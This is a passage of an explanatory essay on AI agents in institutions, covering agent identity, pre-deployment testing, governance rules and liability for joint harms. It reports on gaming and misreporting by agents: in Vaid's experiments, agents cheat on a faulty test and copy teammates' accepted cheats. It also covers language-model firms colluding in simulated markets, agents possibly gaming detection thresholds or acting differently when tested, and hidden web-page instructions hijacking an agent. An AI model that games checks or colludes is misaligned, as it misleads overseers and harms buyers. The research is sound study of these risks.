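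Alex Bowyer, who worked at Zooniverse, then ran an experiment that varied the share of empty pictures. He analysed 1,506 sessions after discarding those in which the share had not been properly controlled, according to the MICO Project's *Blank and non-blank images in Snapshot Serengeti*. Volunteers who saw a smaller share of empty pictures spent less time classifying in that session. One possible reason is that empty pictures take little effort and make the next animal more of a surprise.

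This shows that a task which looks like a waste of time can help keep people interested. It doesn't show that the volunteers left the project or objected to a machine doing their work. A project might get more done in shorter sessions. Suppose a volunteer used to look at 50 pictures, of which 15 contained animals. If they now stop after 25 pictures that all contain animals, they identify ten more pictures with animals. The project loses only if shorter visits also make people less likely to return, and session lengths don't measure that.

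Volunteers have complained about machine learning too. The Kavli Foundation's *Relaying Public Input on Machine Learning to Researchers* reports that volunteers had discussed it on Zooniverse's forum for a decade, but that the tone changed in late 2023. By then ChatGPT had made people more aware of AI, and more humanities projects had begun to use machine learning. One of these used volunteers' work to train a model to understand characters in literature. Nearly a third of Zooniverse's projects have used machine learning. Zooniverse responded to the feedback with new rules about telling volunteers when a project uses it. Volunteers who complain have not necessarily left, and some probably complain because they want to stay.

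The evidence that people leave is more direct when a machine beats or rejects them. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that first-time bidders in online auctions were less likely to return after a program outbid them at the last moment, and that good-faith newcomers to Wikipedia were less likely to stay after their edits were reverted. A volunteer whose task disappears has not been beaten or rejected, and may move to another project.

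Tsvetkova and colleagues warn that AI could also perform worse with fewer volunteers. A model trained on people's classifications needs new ones when a project adds a camera or a species, and someone has to notice its mistakes.

### Groups with robots and language models

What a machine says can influence how people talk to each other. Tsvetkova and colleagues review experiments in which a robot in a small team made remarks that expressed vulnerability. Its human teammates became more likely to admit their own mistakes, console each other and laugh together. The experiments compared these teams with teams whose robot behaved differently, so they don't show that a team does better with a robot than without one.

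Language models can hold much longer conversations than those robots, but few of the experiments described so far compare mixed groups with all-human groups. The trust game by Jiang and colleagues is one of the few that do. In its longer version, players who could not tell the generous bots from people became less willing to trust anyone, including the humans in the group.

Yasseri and colleagues point out that much of the research pairs one person with one machine, so many other experiments cannot detect changes in how people treat each other. They also suggest that people may expect a machine to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. Someone who gets used to this might begin to treat colleagues the same way, or might continue to treat them differently from machines. To find out, researchers would have to measure how people treat each other in groups with and without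 an agent, and again after the agent is removed.

### From a short game to a lasting institution

Randomly assigning people to conditions makes these experiments good at establishing causes, but they are much less reliable as a guide to how large an effect would be in an institution or how long it would last. No session with the noisy bots lasted more than 30 minutes, according to the supplement to Shirado and Christakis's 2017 paper. The players were anonymous, took part once and earned $2 plus a bonus of up to $3. Shirado and Christakis acknowledge that their game lacked the sanctions and policing that real groups use to keep people cooperating.

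Using physical rather than virtual equipment can also change an experiment's result. In Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues' *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (2025), 120 pairs drove either physical or virtual robot cars. People communicated and reciprocated more with the physical cars, so a purely virtual game may make people look less considerate than they are. When the cars also had automatic steering, its effect outweighed that of realism. This finding makes the earlier result more credible, though both studies come from much the same team and use the same kind of task.

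Real roads differ from the experiment in ways that could weaken or strengthen the effect. In the experiment, each driver met the same partner ten times, and both always had the same assistance. On a busy road, two drivers may never meet again, so they have less chance to take turns with each other. But they can return a courtesy to somebody else, and towns develop their own customs. In the "Pittsburgh left", for example, oncoming drivers let the first car turn left when the light changes to green. Such a custom might survive even if some drivers use automatic steering, because many others still follow it.

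Lasting institutions also replace their members. If a tenth of a group leaves each year and newcomers learn only the machine-assisted way, then after seven years fewer than half of the members will have learned the old habit. Switching the machine off would then be harder than in the driving experiment, where everyone had presumably given way to other people before taking part. However, an institution has years to notice the loss and teach the habit again, while the drivers had five rounds.

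## Deploying agents: admission, identity, testing and responsibility

Restoring a habit that people have lost can take years, so it is usually easier to set conditions before agents join an institution. Whoever deploys an agent decides how to test it and whether to disclose who runs it. Whoever runs the institution decides which agents to admit, which rules a machine should enforce and who has to repair any damage.

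### Identifying an agent and reaching its operator

When unapproved agents appeared on the Wikimedia Foundation's wikis, its staff had to investigate who was behind them. Agent identifiers would let staff look this up instead. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) counts identifiers among the shared systems that agents will need, much as the web needs a common protocol for secure connections.

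1. An operator registers with a registrar, which checks who the operator is and records a contact address.
2. The operator gives its agent a secret key, and the registrar publishes a matching public key.
3. The agent signs each request to a website with the secret key.
4. The website checks the signature against the public key. A program without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature.
5. If the agent causes trouble, the website's staff write to the contact address. If nobody answers, they block that key, and the registrar can cancel it everywhere.

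Disclosure alone would not achieve this, as Wikipedia's editors found with TomWikiAssist.

Stopping an agent by blocking its key may leave a job half done, such as a category with only some of its articles moved. Chan and colleagues also discuss separate channels for agent traffic, which a site could close without shutting people out, and ways to undo an agent's actions. Requests to stop an agent need checking, or a company could use them to switch off a rival's agent.

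Many agents log in as the person they act for, so a site's records show the person and not the agent. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) suggests separating the two by adapting existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a person give a program limited access without sharing a password. A shopper could give an agent a token that allows purchases of up to $100 from one shop for an hour. The shop could then record that an agent made the purchase, for whom and within what limits.

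Choosing the limits is the hard part because nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. An agent with limits that are too tight keeps stopping to ask its owner, but if they are too loose, an attacker who hides instructions in a web page may trick the agent into using permissions it did not need.

The best evidence that reachable operators help is how Wikipedia's editors settled conflicts between bots. But those bots' operators were volunteers who cared about Wikipedia, and a company with thousands of agents may answer complaints more slowly or not at all.

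Identifiers can also leak. Ruan (2026) reports in *Governance by Design* that a breach at Moltbook, a social network for agents, exposed 1.5 million tokens that agents used to prove their identity. Anyone holding such a token can act under the agent's name until somebody cancels the token.

A valid identifier doesn't show how well an agent works. Ghoroghi (2026) points out in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* that security checks test whether an agent is compromised, but people also need to know whether an uncompromised agent is competent. A track record could help, but an operator can put a different model behind the same identifier overnight, so the record has to include which model and version did the work.

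Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill a defined role, just as a courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge does, whoever the judge is. This is a good argument for defining what a reviewer or a buyer's agent may do. But a courtroom also depends on being able to identify and remove a judge who takes bribes.

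Identifying agents can compromise the privacy of the people they represent. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks why anyone needs the information and how collecting it affects those people. If every request carried the name of the agent's owner, websites could track that person through all the errands the agent runs. A number plate is a better model because it lets the authorities trace a car without showing every passer-by who owns it. A registrar could likewise hold the owner's name and release it only after a justified complaint.

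### Where the official standards stand

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Booth and his co-authors work, is doing much of the official work. Their paper, published in February 2026, was a draft for comment. The same month, NIST launched a wider programme to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agent identity. The guidelines it produces will be voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

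The draft received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). Responding to a separate NIST request for information about securing agents, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, warned that the identity systems agents rely on were still maturing. In October NIST published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a series on the subject. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed agent identity in three sessions at its latest meeting, in San Francisco. Flanagan observed that many of the problems were decades old.

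US federal agencies also had no unified system for establishing the identity of their own agents, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

The first project in NIST's plan also excludes the agents that Wikipedia, curl and arXiv need help with. Booth and colleagues limit it to agents that organisations run on systems they control, and leave agents from outside, untrusted sources for possible later work. This is a sensible place to start because a company can require its own agents to carry identifiers, but an open-source project can't require that of a stranger's agent that sends it code.

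### Registration binds only those who comply

Registration can work even if spammers and attackers don't register, as long as the institution gives registered agents something that others lack. Suppose a wiki lets registered agents read 100 pages a second and everyone else one page a second. Human readers will never notice the limit, but a company that wants to copy 10 million pages needs 28 hours if it registers and 116 days if it doesn't.

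The scheme makes evasion harder, but a determined operator can still spread its requests over 100 internet addresses, which brings the time back down to 28 hours. The scheme also works less well for writing than for reading, because an agent can pose as a person wherever people may edit or comment without proving who they are. Demanding proof from everyone would drive away people with good reasons for staying anonymous.

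Even so, many serious failures come from operators who are easy to identify. Knight Capital was not trying to hide, and neither was Waymo when its cars blocked junctions. If the Wikimedia Foundation is right about who ran the agents on its servers, that operator was one of the world's best-known AI companies. Registration would mainly help end accidents like these sooner, and stopping fraud would need other defences.

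### Agents that cheat because a teammate did

Testing an agent alone may give misleading results, even if the operator registers it, describes it honestly and runs the test carefully. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to measure how much difference the presence of other agents makes.

Each agent had to write a program and could run a set of tests on it. One test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy a test and told them to report any task they could not complete. An agent could therefore pass every test only by cheating. In some conditions, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' programs, each labelled as accepted or rejected by an automatic check.

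Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Among those that saw a teammate's cheating accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. Seeing one accepted cheat was usually enough to lead an agent to cheat, though this varied by model.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
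| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% is much higher than the 7% for the same model working alone, probably because one sentence in the team instructions said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid added only that sentence to the instructions for agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

Agents that rarely cheat in solo tests can still cheat often in a large team. If each of 16 agents independently has a 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69%. If the automatic check accepts the cheat and everyone sees it, 94% of the team will cheat in the next round. Averaged over teams with and without a first cheat, about ten or eleven of the 16 agents would cheat in that round, while testing the same agents separately would have found about one cheater.

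Agents seem to copy an accepted cheat both because they treat acceptance as permission and because they can see working code in the record. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%, so the acceptance itself has an effect. But in another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. A check that catches nearly every cheat can therefore still spread cheating if other agents can read the rejected code. Vaid suggests testing whether removing the rejected code would help.

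Timing also matters for warnings. When an honest agent warned the team that the test was faulty, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Handing each new task to a new agent, with only the previous agent's notes, seems to be a simple protection. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not.

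Not every agent was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, but when the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

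Most of the experiments used one model and a cheat that Vaid had planted, and every task was a programming problem that no honest answer could pass. The 94% therefore doesn't predict how often agents will cheat at work. It does show that an agent can behave very differently in a team than it does alone, so operators should let agents see each other's graded work during testing.

### Testing agents together with people

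Vaid's experiments involved no people, so they could not show what happens to people who work alongside such agents. Testing this requires human participants and could involve the following steps.

1. Choose a real task from the institution, such as reviewing code or trading goods, and keep its normal rules.
2. Assign participants at random to groups of the same size. Some contain 12 people, some nine people and three agents, and some 12 agents.
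3. Measure the results for the people separately, including what they earn, how long they wait and how much time they spend fixing other participants' mistakes.
4. Remove the agents from the mixed groups and measure how the people treat each other afterwards.

Step 3 matters because a group's average earnings can rise while the people in it earn less. Suppose people earn $10 an hour in the all-human groups. In the mixed groups, where a quarter of the members are agents, people earn $7 and the agents earn $30 for their owners. The average rises to $12.75, although each person in the mixed groups earns $3 less.

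The all-machine groups help show why mixed groups fail. If they fail too, the agents probably have trouble coordinating with each other, as in Vaid's teams. If all-human and all-machine groups both do well but mixed groups do badly, the cause is probably a mismatch between people and machines, such as different conventions.

Such tests need many participants, because people in the same group affect each other and so provide less independent evidence. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the total number of people by 1 + (n − 1)r, where n is the number of people measured in each group and r is the correlation between their results. With 12 people per group and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 3.2, so 240 people provide about as much evidence as 75 people tested separately.

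Törnberg proposes a cheaper kind of experiment that uses only agents. Researchers would give identical populations of agents the same tasks under different rules, which is impossible with human societies, and compare the results. For example, they could plant errors in scientific papers and count how many the agents catch under each set of rules. An institution could try many rules this way and then test the best two or three with people. It would still need the second stage because people may react to agents in ways that agent-only experiments would not reveal. Törnberg has a stake in this approach because he has built a journal for AI researchers in which to study such rules.

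No test before deployment can guarantee that agents will work well in a real institution. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) stress in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that a system can produce a bad result even when each part behaves well, and a real institution has more parts than any test. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Institutional AI* that models may also act differently if they recognise a test, and conclude that some rules have to operate while the agents are working.

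### Governance graphs

Pierucci and colleagues propose a governance graph, a public diagram of the states a participant can be in and the permitted moves between them. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a version of it in a companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI*. In that version, a firm starts as active. If it appears to break a rule, it receives a warning, then fines, and finally a suspension from the market. It can return to good standing by waiting out a penalty or improving its conduct.

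Two programs run the system. The Oracle compares public market data with fixed thresholds and opens a case when a firm crosses them. The Controller applies the penalty. It can make only the moves in the published graph, and it adds each one to a log that nobody can rewrite.

The experiment used a market with two firms and two goods, in which each firm can make one of the goods more cheaply. The firms choose how much of each good to sell, and they can collude by taking one good each. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, which used unit costs of 40 and 50 and set the price of each good at 100 minus half the total quantity of it on sale. With these numbers, competing firms each sell 46.7 units of their cheaper good and 26.7 of the other at a price of 63.3, and each earns 1,444 a round. If each firm sells only its cheaper good, it can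 sell 60 units at a price of 70 and earn 1,800.

Collusion is then worth 356 a round to each firm. A penalty S, imposed with probability p, removes the incentive to collude if pS is at least 356. If the Oracle detects collusion half the time, the penalty has to be at least 711. The graph's fines rise from 35% to 75% and then 100% of a round's profit. For a firm earning 1,800 a round, the lowest fine would be 630, which is too small, but the next would be 1,350, which is enough.

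Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this system with a market without rules and one where the agents' instructions banned collusion. They ran each market 90 times with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored from 0 to 4 how far the firms had divided the market.

| | No rules | Written ban only | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe division (score 4) | 50.0% of runs | 44.4% | 5.6% |
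| Strong or severe division (score 3 or 4) | 71.1% of runs | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and firms run by GPT-5 Mini divided the market more when it was in place. Vaid's agents also broke a written rule once the system around them seemed to reward doing so. Instructions alone are evidently a weak safeguard when an agent can do better by ignoring them.

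The threat of penalties in the graph did not prevent most violations, however. The Controller imposed 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs included at least one warning or penalty. The agents changed course in about the fifth round on average, after penalties had begun. They also received a notice of their standing every round, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of losing money from the effect of frequent reminders.

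A more serious weakness is that the Oracle's thresholds and the final score both depend on how specialised the firms are and how concentrated each market is. An agent that learned to stay just below the thresholds would improve its score whether or not it had begun to compete. The score also doesn't measure what buyers pay. Lin and colleagues found that firms often settled with one near 80 units of a good and the other near 5. The formula above then gives a price of 57.5, which is lower than under competition, although the market looks severely divided. The firms' profits did fall under the graph, but fines account for part of the drop.

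The experiment is good evidence that automatic penalties can change what agents do, but much weaker evidence that the change helped anyone. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game the thresholds and that a two-firm market is very simple.

### Blocking, punishing and judging

An institution can sometimes make a violation impossible instead of punishing it. For example, an order limit can reject a broker's faulty trades. Ghoroghi proposes a similar safeguard for buildings, a program that would check each command from an agent before it reached the heating system and refuse any likely to make a room dangerously cold. This protects people even if fines do not deter the agent.

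But the checker's model of the building may be wrong, so Ghoroghi wants a safe default setting for when the checker refuses a command, and continued monitoring after it permits one. When agents share a limit, such as the total power a building can draw, each approved request leaves less for the next, so agents have a reason to rush to submit theirs first. A checker that handles requests in order of arrival would bring back the races for speed that batch auctions were designed to end.

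Both approaches also face the objection that fixed rules cannot capture human judgement. A firm may concentrate on one good because it has agreed to stay out of the other market, or because it makes that good more cheaply. The Oracle allows for expected cost differences in one simple market, but in a real one it would not be able to tell these two reasons apart. A language model could weigh more of the circumstances but would be less predictable.

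Törnberg's seven principles for AI institutions leave more room for judgement. Participants should contribute to what they use, and those with authority should be open to challenge. Different functions should stay separate, and reviewers should judge independently. Institutions should reward criticism, leave the choice of goals to people and revise their own rules. A governance graph meets some of these principles, since its rules and decisions are public and separate programs detect and punish violations. But it has no independent appeal and no rule for who may set the thresholds.

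Törnberg's principles are less exact than a graph, and he expects participants to game them. He suggests, for example, that a journal could let operators submit papers only if they have earned credits by reviewing other papers. If each paper needs three reviews, an operator whose agents submit 100 papers has to supply 300 reviews, so reviewing capacity grows with demand. But agents could earn credits with superficial reviews or by approving each other's work, and someone would then have to review the reviews. Törnberg derives the principles mainly from research on human institutions, and says nobody can assume they will work for agents until they have been tested.

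A reasonable compromise is to automate steps that are easy to reverse, such as warnings and brief pauses, and require a person to approve long suspensions and decide appeals. This fails if there are more cases than people can review, as happened at large services that handled copyright notices. Ghoroghi adds a useful test. If the people present could alter a rule in a way that badly hurts people who are absent, changing it should require a more demanding procedure, provided that the harm would be worse than the delay. By that test, an operator should be able to adjust a detection threshold quickly, but abolishing appeals should require the more demanding procedure.

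### Who answers for a harm that no single agent caused

Suppose a supplier has 100 packs of a drug, and a clinic will need ten. Ten pharmacies each have an agent instructed to order early if stocks look low. Each agent orders 12 packs, the supplier runs out and the clinic gets none. If any one pharmacy had ordered nothing, the other nine would still have asked for 108 packs, so each pharmacy can truthfully say that the clinic would have gone short even without its order.

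Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. They make exceptions, such as when two fires merge and either alone would have burned the house down, but here no single order was large enough to cause the shortage. Auditing each agent separately would also find nothing wrong. Pierucci and colleagues describe the same problem in markets where every agent faithfully pursues its own firm's profit and the agents end up colluding.

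Hammond and colleagues warn that responsibility can become diffuse when many agents contribute to an outcome. They recommend testing agents in groups, documenting how they interact and building infrastructure that traces actions to people. These steps would help establish who did what, but if ten pharmacies all followed the rules, someone would still have to decide how to share the cost among them.

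Existing law is clearer about a single agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that their system did not cause it or that others were also at fault. Each pharmacy would make the last two arguments.

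The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim all of it from any one of them, and that company must then recover the others' shares. Victims therefore don't have to work out how much each company contributed. But the directive covers only defective products, and the pharmacies' agents arguably were not defective. It also covers only certain kinds of damage to individuals, mainly injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not compensate a maintainer who loses a month to reading machine-written reports. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

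Making every operator liable for all of a joint harm would encourage operators to consider how their agents interact, but it could bankrupt a small firm over an order of 12 packs. Splitting the cost by contribution is fairer, but it requires logs and identifiers that most institutions lack. It also gives an operator that contributes only a tenth of a harm little reason to prevent it.

The organisation that runs the institution is often better placed to act, because it sees all the orders and can change the rules. Financial regulators divided responsibility roughly this way. They penalised Knight for failing to control its own software, but after the Flash Crash they also had exchanges adopt price bands for everyone. Under a similar division, operators would be responsible for what their own agents do, and institutions for rules that turn ordinary conduct into a shared loss. In the example,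 the supplier could have reserved ten packs for clinics, which no pharmacy's agent could have done.
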